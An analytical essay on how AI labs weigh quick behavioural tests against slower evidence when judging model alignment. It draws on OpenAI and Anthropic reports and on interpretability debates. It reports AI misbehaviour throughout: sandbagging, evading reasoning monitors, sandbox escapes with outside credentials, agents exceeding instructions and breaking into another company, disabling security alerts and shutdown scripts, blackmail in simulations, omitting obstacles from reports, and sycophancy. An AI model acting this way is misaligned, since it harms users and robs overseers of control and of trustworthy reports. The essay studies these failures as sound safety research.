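Comparing A with B cancels out any part of the gap that both models share. If a test overstates both models' performance by 20 points, A's measured lead over B is still accurate. But A is good enough only if *T*A + *G*A reaches the required level, so that judgement depends on A's whole gap, including the part it shares with B.

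Suppose that, on the earlier scale where a model needs 80, A stands at 85 and B at 75 after many tests. Each gap averages zero, with a standard deviation of 15. If the two gaps have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 15 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 6.7. The team can then be 93% sure that A is better than B, but only 63% sure that A is good enough. If the gaps are unrelated, the standard deviation of the difference is about 21, and the team can be only 68% sure that A is better. It can still be 63% sure that A is good enough.

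Fast tests are most reliable for comparing similar models, such as two versions of one model a week apart, on the kind of task the test contains. Any gap between test results and behaviour elsewhere is likely to be about the same for both models. Researchers use fast tests this way to choose between training methods, which is sound unless one method makes the model better at recognising tests or trains it on the test itself. Comparisons between generations are riskier, because a new model may recognise a scenario as a test when the old one did not.

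In OpenAI's results, the gap between test and production results varies by 27.2 points across the six models, so a model could trail another by as much as 27 points in the test and still do better in production. In practice the ranking mostly held, which suggests that the test picked up real differences between the models. This is encouraging, but the evidence covers only one kind of behaviour.

The test is a much weaker guide to whether any of the six models is good enough. If the overall success rate of 46.1% is roughly the average for the six models, adding gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 points puts their average in production between 56% and 84%. The models would then have ranked in the order the test suggested and handled warnings better than it suggested, but still have got at least one in six wrong on average.

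Hsu and Arnesen could measure this because coding agents run into warnings every day. OpenAI says it has started tracking the gap directly, and other labs could do the same for any failure that appears regularly in their records. For blackmail and other extreme behaviour, labs have almost no record of real situations to compare with the tests, and they would not want to wait until they had one.

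## On what evidence have labs judged their alignment work good enough?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of the evidence behind their decisions to release a model. Both rely heavily on behavioural tests that give results within hours or days, and also use slower evidence, such as records of what models have done in real use. In their formal verdicts, they mostly judge one model at a time and leave open whether the same methods will work on later ones.

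### OpenAI's evidence

OpenAI's December 2026 account of how it measures alignment describes three sources of evidence. One is a fixed set of tests for faults that the company has already seen. For the GPT-6.2 models, the tests covered getting round restrictions, misleading users about obstacles, taking destructive or unauthorised actions, obeying unauthorised requests from other agents, and breaking OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour. The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on two other models, lists similar tests, including some of whether a model obeys restrictions and respects warnings.

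OpenAI also tracks how often monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and staff use this to decide whether to continue, change or pause the training. Other monitors watch models that employees use inside the company. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent applied this to security notifications as well and disabled them, a failure few people would have thought to test for in advance.

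The third source is adversarial auditing by the AI auditors described earlier, which can change a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. When they find a fault that the fixed tests miss, OpenAI confirms it and builds a new fixed test from it. Researchers can then check overnight for a fault that first took months of monitoring or a lot of searching to find, so it is less likely to return unnoticed. But passing many of these tests is mainly evidence that a model lacks the faults OpenAI already knows about.

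According to Transformer, OpenAI described the "underlying alignment" of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the main protection against harm from misalignment. OpenAI treated monitoring of the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) as an extra layer. It had found that models of this class could evade those monitors when told to try, but it also reported that Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

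That comparison comes from behavioural tests, so OpenAI's confidence in its main protection depends largely on how the model behaves when tested. A model can sandbag, or deliberately do worse on a test than it could. OpenAI wrote that if Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

### Anthropic's argument for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the alignment faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that a severe fault affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from most of the remaining faults. A lab that argues this way can release a model without being sure that the model is aligned, as long as it trusts the safeguards.

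Anthropic gives four grounds for thinking it hasn't missed a severe and pervasive fault: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers deliberately made adversarial, a review of these models' training, and an assessment of their alignment. In its view, two of these grounds make such a fault "unlikely" and the other two make it only "somewhat unlikely". It reaches its stronger verdict, "very unlikely", by combining all four.

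How much it helps to combine the four checks depends on whether they could all miss the same fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having a severe fault. A sound model passes all four checks, while a faulty one has a 1 in 4 chance of passing each. If the checks are independent, a faulty model passes all four once in 256 times, and four passes reduce the chance of a fault to about 0.04%.

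Suppose there is also a 5% chance that a faulty model can pass every check for the same reason, such as an ability to recognise tests (evaluation awareness). The chance of a fault after four passes is then about 0.6%, roughly 14 times higher. One of Anthropic's four grounds, a review of the training data, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the finished model behaves. But Anthropic lists evaluation awareness among the limitations of its argument. It also lists the possibilities that models are better at acting covertly than it believes and that relevant abilities could change suddenly in larger models.

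In November 2026 Anthropic again judged the risk low for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the evidence as monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, interpretability research and tests by outside organisations. In one of Anthropic's own tests, researchers ran models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. The researchers had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and models could solve most of the tasks only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

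Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so the fall might only show that it had become better at recognising the test. Other results make this unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's audits, which cheema discusses, awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in only 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth of the rate for Mythos 5.1. The audits and the sandbox tests used different scenarios, however, so the two models' awareness could still have differed in the sandbox.

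According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when monitors couldn't see its reasoning. The company still considered the model's absolute ability to act covertly low enough to support an argument that relies on catching harmful behaviour.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low but says such verdicts are ultimately based on "vibes". By his account, Anthropic collects a lot of data, the numbers rise a little with each model, and people decide whether a threshold has been crossed. He thinks this usually leads to good decisions. But because "low" doesn't specify a probability, outsiders can't easily tell whether the evidence justifies the verdict or what result would have changed it. In terms of the earlier rule, they know neither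 *p*, the lab's confidence that the model will behave acceptably, nor *t*, the confidence it requires.

The table sorts the main evidence by how soon it arrives.

| Kind of evidence | OpenAI | Anthropic | How soon it arrives | What the labs say could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Fixed tests for known faults | Tests such as the sandbox scenarios | Often hours or days | Models may recognise the test and act differently |
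| Monitoring | Flags during training and records of internal use | Monitoring during training and reviews of internal transcripts | During training, or after months for rare faults | Monitors may miss faults, and internal use may not be typical |
| Audits | AI auditors that adapt their attacks | Automated audits, plus testing by outside organisations | Depends on the time and computing power available | Some faults may appear only in situations that are hard to find |
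| Interpretability | Not one of its three main approaches | Part of the evidence on risk, and used to study evaluation awareness | A reading can be quick, but learning how far to trust it can take years | Models may recognise tests more often than the readings suggest |

### This model and the next one

A lab can reasonably conclude that one model is safe enough to release without concluding that its approach to alignment will keep working. The two conclusions are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos Preview, and three days after publication the company clarified that two sections were about risks from faults like those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks.

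OpenAI made a similar clarification in September, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It expanded the card's limitations to say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It also explained which alignment tests it had built only after training, which matters because the model can't have trained on them.

Both clarifications narrowed what readers could conclude, and Chen and colleagues did much the same when they dropped "reliably" from the title of their study. Researchers seem prone to stating good results too broadly at first. But a broad statement in a summary doesn't show that the people who decided on the release believed it. The labs also corrected these statements quickly, and they now state the general limitation openly. OpenAI writes that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not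 be enough for the next. Denar.mk quotes a similar warning from Anthropic, which expects behaviour in real use to become harder to predict as models improve.

In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of catastrophe from the company's misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its automated assessment had found little misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5. The company judged the alignment risk from Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stricter safeguards, to be very low, and still cited that judgement on 24 July.

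In August Anthropic raised its estimate from very low to low. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Those incidents, rather than a routine alignment score, led it to revise the estimate.

In the later sandbox tests, Mythos 5 used something outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, which makes the earlier verdict look overconfident. The result doesn't directly contradict the verdict, because the researchers built the scenarios to tempt models into escaping, and taking a password in a test is much less serious than causing a catastrophe. But it shows that a model could do well in a broad automated assessment and still have a strong tendency to break out of its environment to finish a task.

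### Why some researchers became more optimistic

The formal reports say little about whether current methods will be enough in the long run, but several researchers have given their own views. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, explains his in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In 2025, models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were lying, cheating on coding tests and, in simulations, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. This made him nervous enough to write an internal memo. By January 2026 he thought there was solid evidence that developers could manage such problems while continuing to scale up this kind of training.

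His main evidence comes from automated audits like those described earlier, which he calls very imperfect but the best alignment metric so far. On this metric, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better in September 2025 than Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Results from fixed tests and users' impressions were consistent with this improvement. He was also encouraged that the remedies were simple. To stop models from doing things like blackmail, Anthropic made some new training examples and prompts, and such behaviour "went to essentially 0" from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

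Leike considered whether the models scored well only because they had learned to recognise the audits. Anthropic found and removed training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested, and the final model was both less aware and less misaligned. If awareness had been the main reason for the good scores, reducing it should have made them worse, so this is evidence that the model had not merely learned to behave well when tested. The evidence is specific to Opus 4.5, and Anthropic later measured high awareness in other models.

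The "essentially 0" score depends more on which situations the researchers tried. In the earlier comparison, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases when researchers partly suppressed its awareness of being tested. In 2026 Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four further kinds of failure by leading models in simulations: covertly changing code, helping users to commit fraud, mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later, and coaching whistleblowers. These case studies don't give a rate for any one model, but they show why a score of zero on known scenarios can't rule out misbehaviour in new ones.

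Leike also qualifies his optimism. He says alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what models produce. He calls aligning models whose output people can't understand an unsolved problem, and expects that work to feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". His team also spent much of 2025 on supervising difficult tasks with no clear right answer, but made little progress.

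He plans to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that people trust to do it. He thinks the team can get there gradually by improving its safeguards with each model, and that people will still be able to check the model's work when it is as capable as they are. One reader replies that human science corrects its mistakes partly because different groups make different ones. If copies of one model did most of the research, they might all make the same subtle mistake, with no independent group to notice it.

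Even before he had the audit scores, Leike told 80,000 Hours that alignment would probably work out, partly because researchers had an approach "that we can actually iterate on". He was treating the ability to get feedback as a reason for confidence. This is reasonable up to a point, since people usually do better on problems where they can try things and correct mistakes. It becomes a bias if they are equally confident about parts of the problem where they can't see their mistakes.

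Adrià Garriga-Alonso relies on a similar argument. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models pick up an understanding of human values from pretraining text. He also thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it, because training is expensive, progress is smooth, and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

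This depends on whether failures will be both survivable and visible, and depends little on benchmark scores. Smooth progress makes failures more survivable, but a scheming model might not produce a failure anyone could learn from until it could do great harm.

In January 2026, David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. That cuts the odds of extinction by a factor of between about 8 (from 40% to 8%) and 19 (from 50% to 5%). Evidence justifies a change of that size if it is 8 to 19 times as likely in a world that avoids extinction as in one that doesn't.

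Dalrymple thinks current models are better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker but trusted models to oversee stronger ones. Good behaviour now is strong evidence that things will go well if alignment gets steadily harder from today's models onwards. But if the danger begins only when models surpass people, we would see good behaviour now whether or not things go well later, so it should barely change the odds. Much of the disagreement about his estimate is over which of these is true.

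Transformer replies to the optimists that nobody has yet faced the hardest part of the problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, agree with Leike that overseeing systems smarter than people is the crucial test. Greenblatt says "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability, though oversight methods have worked better than he expected. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from an internal Anthropic document, likewise describes most current models as "pretty well aligned".

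So the people closest to the scores often hold both views, and the good scores have not persuaded them that the harder problem is solved. Someone could also accept Dalrymple's lower estimate of risk, a 92–95% chance of avoiding extinction, and still think current methods nowhere near good enough. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whose remarks Transformer reports, applies a stricter standard, under which companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors.

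### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI explicitly chose good measurements over people's doubts about an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI began releasing on 24 April 2025, turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

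OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual offline tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. It decided to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

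A flattering model would be expected to do well in the A/B test, so the user ratings would probably have looked good whether or not the testers were right to worry. The ratings were therefore almost no evidence against the testers' concern, but OpenAI treated them as a reason to set it aside. This comes close to legibility bias, with clear numbers getting more weight than they deserved.

The numbers were easier to defend than the testers' opinions. Speed was not the main difference, because both were available before launch. Goodhart's law also played a part, since the company had used user ratings both to train the model and to judge it. A lab also has an obvious commercial reason to release something that users like.

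The testers' warning was also less clear than it seems in hindsight. They were more concerned about the model's tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. Whether OpenAI should have stopped the launch depends on how often testers were uneasy about updates that turned out fine. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault and testers are uneasy about 80% of the faulty ones. Their unease then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 64% if they are also uneasy about 5% of the sound updates, but only to 15% if they are uneasy about half of them. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had such doubts.

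The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday feedback from real use showed that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or personality, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. That commitment directly addresses legibility bias, but it works only if someone notices the problem and is willing to block the launch despite good metrics.

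### Expectations before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI assessed its GPT-5.6 models shortly before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In cybersecurity tests, the models could find vulnerabilities but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. In coding tests, however, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards reduced the risks sufficiently.

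The assessment gave some warning that an agent might exceed its instructions, but little reason to expect it to break into another company successfully. The low chance of success can make the tendency to exceed instructions seem less important. Suppose the tests suggest that an agent attempts an unauthorised attack in 2% of tasks and that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. The risk of a successful attack is then 1 in 50,000 per task. If real targets are easier than those in the tests and one attempt in ten succeeds, the risk rises to 1 in 500 at the same rate of attempts.

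OpenAI's statement about hardened targets could therefore have been true and still left people unprepared for an attack on a less protected one. OpenAI was also describing the GPT-5.6 models as prepared for release, and agents in an internal hacking test may work under different conditions.

This is a poor example of labs ignoring slow alignment research in favour of quick scores, because both findings came from tests, including the worrying one about agents exceeding their instructions. If OpenAI was too confident, a more likely reason is that it relied on a limit to the models' abilities that held in its tests but not outside them.

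### The release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of the results of internal tests. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. The model was a new version of OpenAI's flagship, so the company had plenty to gain from releasing it.

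This counts against a simple version of the claim, in which labs run tests mainly to reassure themselves, since quick, measurable feedback can make a lab more cautious when the result is bad. It doesn't count much against a more careful version, because GPT-6.1 Astra failed in ways that OpenAI could already measure. A bias toward measurable feedback would lead a lab to take clear scores seriously, whether good or bad, and would do the most damage when a fault didn't show up in any score.

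The timing suggests another explanation. By then OpenAI had disclosed several security incidents and was under scrutiny, so it may have demanded more of GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have a few months earlier. That is, it may have raised *t* rather than become better at estimating *p*. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That restriction reduces the harm a misaligned model can do during training, so OpenAI was evidently not relying on alignment alone.

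OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. As Zvi pointed out, Astra was more likely than the model already on sale to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Poor communication of that kind was one of the reasons OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, though Astra may still have been much better than GPT-6.1. OpenAI showed in September that it was willing to stop a release, but it didn't set a clear standard for what would be good enough.

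### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and published an essay criticising the company's safety culture. In three and a half years he had overseen the reports on 12 major launches and led the drafting of its current framework for severe risks, so he knew the evidence behind the company's safety verdicts unusually well.

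In an essay that Mowshowitz quotes at length, Robinson argues that labs should operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with careful planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. He says that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He thinks that before labs build much more capable models, they need new science to ensure that those models make safe choices when nobody is watching. In an interview, he called alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one, because more effort and money won't solve it while nobody knows how.

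Some OpenAI employees replied in public, speaking for themselves and not the company. Joshua Achiam called the central criticism "substantial and correct". He thinks practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. Another employee, who posts as roon, defended OpenAI's policy of releasing models in stages and learning from each release. He was replying to Miles Brundage, who regrets helping to popularise that policy. Brundage still thinks developers should learn from experience, but he objects to releasing models with known flaws when this only speeds up the release and teaches developers nothing new.

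Robinson and Brundage criticise different mistakes. If a lab releases a model with a flaw it already knows about, its measurements worked but its standard is too low. If it lacks the science to predict what a model will do unobserved, good scores could make it overconfident. Robinson's call for new science fits the second problem, but he doesn't say that fast feedback caused it. Much of what he describes, such as the lack of people with safety engineering experience, could happen in a lab that interpreted every test result correctly.

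## Is following fast feedback the better policy?

Researchers can have good reasons to prefer measurable work, whether or not anyone profits from it. Feedback shows them when they are wrong, and a field without it can follow a mistaken idea for years. Quick results are also more likely to arrive in time to be useful. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made this case in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025, after trying a more ambitious approach.

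The team had hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, explaining everything a model does from its internal computations. It now picks problems it thinks matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and uses whatever method solves them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had already lowered his hopes by July 2025. Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with him says that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people muddle through if other techniques fill the gaps.

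Projects now start from a "North Star", the team's name for a real goal such as stopping models from acting differently when tested. The goal usually concerns future models, which nobody can study yet, so the researchers choose a proxy task on today's models that gives them objective feedback on their progress. The search for a planted hidden objective, described earlier, is one example. A proxy task can also be a single prediction, such as that a small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. To decide whether a task is worth using, the team asks whether success would make them believe they had made progress towards the real goal.

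### A quick score that misled the team

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a model's activity more accurately if it can use more features at once, so researchers compare designs by how much error remains at a given level of sparsity. DeepMind's team found designs that did better by this standard. The team now thinks it made significant tactical errors in 2024 and would have progressed much faster if it had used proxy tasks instead.

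The team learned more when it tested what the technique was good for. It had predicted that a classifier built from readable features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. The technique also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. But autoencoders helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal signal for whether it can recall facts about a person or place. The team concluded that the technique is useful for discovery, but researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it.

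An invented example shows why the two kinds of measure differed so much. Suppose the researchers think there is a 50% chance that autoencoders will give them a usable picture of a model. Good engineering will probably reduce the error either way, say with 90% probability if the picture is usable and 85% if it isn't. A fall in the error should raise their estimate only to 51%. Now suppose the prediction about unfamiliar data has a 70% chance of coming true if the picture is usable and a 20% chance if it isn't. Success would raise the estimate to 78%, and failure would lower it to 27%.

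**Both measures were quick, but only the second had a real chance of showing the team that it was on the wrong track.** The team argues for measurable work, yet it lost much of 2024 to work that was already measurable. Its experience therefore supports choosing measures that bear on the goal, even slow ones, at least as much as choosing quick ones.

### Finding mistakes sooner

A well-chosen quick test can correct a mistake within days. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that the shutdown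 did, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

Without such tests, a field can take years to discover that its methods don't work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, early success on a very simple model helped bring tens of millions of dollars into interpretability, but researchers were confused again by 2024 or 2025. A longstanding critic of the field, commenting under DeepMind's essay, calls this outcome entirely foreseeable and wants researchers to ask why one approach dominated for so long.

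To avoid long detours, DeepMind's team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working. Suppose a team has ten ideas, only one of which works, and tries them in random order. If each idea takes a year to assess, finding the one that works will take 5.5 years on average. With a reliable two-week test, it will take 11 weeks. But if the test rejects good ideas half the time, the team has an even chance of discarding the only idea that works. DeepMind's team partly allows for this by suggesting one extension for projects that show signs of progress, and longer limits in areas where feedback is inherently slow.

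Another reader draws the opposite lesson from the streetlight joke and recommends looking under the lamp post first, because you'll find the keys sooner if they are there. Suppose the keys have a 20% chance of being under the lamp, where a search takes five minutes, and an 80% chance of being in the park, where it takes an hour. Starting under the lamp takes 53 minutes on average, and starting in the park takes 61. The drunk man's mistake is to stay under the lamp after the first five minutes. Researchers can easily make the same mistake, since they can nearly always improve a score a little more.

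### Two deadlines

Researchers working to a deadline have a separate reason to prefer quick work. DeepMind's team wants its research to be useful within about ten years, and particularly values results within two to five years, in case AGI arrives that soon. *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety* quotes an interview in which Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at the company, describes a planning horizon that is often three months to five years.

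Suppose a team can do measurable work that adds 10 points of safety a year. It could instead spend six years on a slow project with a 30% chance of adding 500 points (150 on average), then return to measurable work. Results count only if they arrive before someone builds dangerously capable AI.

| Time until dangerous AI | Measurable work throughout | Slow project first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 points | 0 points |
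| 10 years | 100 points | 190 points on average |

If the team has ten years, it can finish the slow project and still do four years of measurable work, so choosing the slow project produces far more than doing only measurable work. With only three years, the team can't finish the slow project and gets nothing from it, even though a finished one averages 25 points per year of work, against 10 for measurable work.

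If the team thinks the two deadlines are equally likely, it should expect 65 points from measurable work and 95 from starting with the slow project. Measurable work is the better choice only if the chance of the short deadline is above 75%. But if a breakthrough were worth 200 points instead of 500, the two plans would tie at 100 points with ten years to go, and any chance of a short deadline would make measurable work the better choice. The value of a breakthrough therefore matters as much as the deadline, and is much harder to estimate.

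This argument is about how soon research becomes useful, which can differ from how soon researchers get feedback. A six-year project might give clear signs of progress every month and still finish too late. A short deadline can also be a reason to put more effort into slow work now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this case for interpretability, which he says must move fast to "mature in time to matter".

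Automated researchers could change the calculation too. If they cut the slow project to two years, it would be worth 160 points on average even under the short deadline, compared with 30 for measurable work. Measurable work would catch up only if they made it 7.5 times as productive. That is plausible, since the automated researchers described earlier did well on problems with a clear score.

### Breakthroughs that nobody can plan

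In the discussion under Google DeepMind's essay, alignment researcher Richard Ngo objects to how the team chooses its projects. He argues that people who think mainly about impact and results within ten years will tend to miss important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them.

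If Ngo is right, nobody can estimate the slow project's payoff, so a team that compares expected payoffs will pass over the most valuable research because it can't say what that research is for. However, the same uncertainty makes it hard to know which curious researcher to support. Even Newton, whom we remember for his mechanics, spent years on alchemy. DeepMind's team answers that the hard part is "figuring out which ideas are the great ones", and accepts that some of the field should do undirected research.

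Shah replies to Ngo that the vast majority of progress in the world is incremental. He thinks researchers can substantially reduce risk before they understand intelligence from first principles. Another participant agrees that no single advance is likely to solve alignment, and adds that searching for a completely new approach might reduce risk even more or waste a lot of time.

Ngo then clarifies that he has two complaints. He thinks some safety work no longer tries to make models more aligned and mainly aims to influence politicians. Other work does try, but through engineering, and he wants more science that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence. He doesn't think everyone will die without such science, since engineering might reduce the danger, but he thinks that would take luck and that engineering can also do harm. Shah agrees that it could do harm, but expects it to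 reduce risk substantially overall.

Ngo also says that the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, put the study of cognition on hold in favour of more legible metrics. If so, following metrics has worked very well for AI capabilities, which have since improved enormously. But that success may be a poor guide to alignment. People soon notice if a model that scores well on coding tests can't write working code, whereas a model that scores well on honesty tests could deceive them for a long time.

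DeepMind's team thinks its own field has the opposite bias. It expects interpretability researchers to do too much curiosity-driven science because they enjoy it, and says that many of them, including its own members, are drawn to fancy techniques when simple ones would do. If so, a little more attention to measurable results would correct the bias. The team says it is hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded, so this is a judgement about colleagues rather than a finding.

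### Proxy tasks that stop working

Proxy tasks can drift away from the goal once researchers optimise for them, as Goodhart's law predicts. DeepMind's team recommends regularly looking for ways a task might diverge from the real goal, and replacing it when it does. This is sensible, but researchers can't always tell when a task has stopped tracking the goal, because they use proxies when the goal itself is hard to measure.

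One precaution is to avoid optimising for the final measurement. When Anthropic's researchers made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, they could safely look for the method that best suppressed this awareness. If they had looked for the method that produced the most misbehaviour, the misbehaviour rate they measured would have been meaningless. Jack Lindsey, who led that work, finds objective tasks useful for checking an insight at the end of a project, but is wary of focusing on them along the way. DeepMind's team considers his group unusually successful at exploratory research. It attributes this partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, which most researchers don't have.

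A proxy task can also stop working because the models change. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. This is currently one of the best ways to make a model reveal a secret. One participant in the discussion expects it to work less well on smarter models, which could recognise the trick, and suggests testing this by teaching today's models about prefill attacks.

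Reading a model's written reasoning solved the shutdown puzzle quickly, but it could become less informative in the same way. A model that can work out more steps silently doesn't need to write as much of its reasoning down. Nanda reports that OpenAI's Astra can do about 7.2 steps of arithmetic in a row without writing anything down, compared with 4.1 for the next best models.

### The ambitious alternative

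Four days after DeepMind's essay, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks. Gao compares behavioural tests to debugging a program by printing out a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can mislead, whereas a proper debugger can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also argues that developers who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will fail.

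Gao calls good empirical feedback essential to a field's health and thinks ambitious interpretability has plenty of it. Researchers could replace part of a model's activity with what a human-readable explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs well. They could also test whether a proposed circuit, a small part of the model, is enough by itself to produce the behaviour it supposedly explains.

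The field has made progress by measures like these. In 2022 researchers explained how a model does a simple language task using a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, or over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Gao's team trained new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

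Gao says that every technique currently scores zero on the strictest measures the field can devise. Success on one of them would easily pass DeepMind's test, because it would be very strong evidence of understanding. But researchers can't choose between two imperfect methods if both score zero. They need a weaker measure that shows partial progress, and such measures are also easier to pass without understanding much. Gao plans to move to stricter measures as methods improve, starting with a very small model and working up to larger ones.

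One reader doubts that anyone could fully understand a large model, because it contains more detail than a person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out any hidden structure elsewhere in the model that changes the answer. Another reader argues for trying anyway, because optimising against a warning signal makes models more likely to hide the problem, while a deeper understanding might let developers correct its cause. This reader thinks a project should count as "promising" if it could lead somewhere with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour, even if its results look very limited now.

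Other researchers are still making slow bets of this kind. The Alignment Research Center, which posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, is looking for mechanistic explanations of what neural networks do that it can use to detect and correct misalignment. Its executive director calls this an "ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

### Results from the pragmatic approach

Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that DeepMind's interpretability researchers helped deploy probes to defend against misuse of Gemini. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse calculations the model has already made, whereas a text classifier has to run a second language model over the whole output. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which probes often detected problems earlier and more efficiently than text classifiers.

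The team also built simple AI agents that compare two versions of a model and report how their behaviour differs. Safety researchers can use these agents to see quickly what a new training method has changed, and several of DeepMind's alignment projects have already used them.

In another project, the team traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour to fine-tuning on examples of good answers, a finding Engels and colleagues describe as surprising. The obvious remedy was to remove examples that showed unwanted behaviour, but the simple filters the team tried failed. Fast feedback is most useful in cases like this, where researchers learn that a plausible idea is wrong before anyone relies on it.

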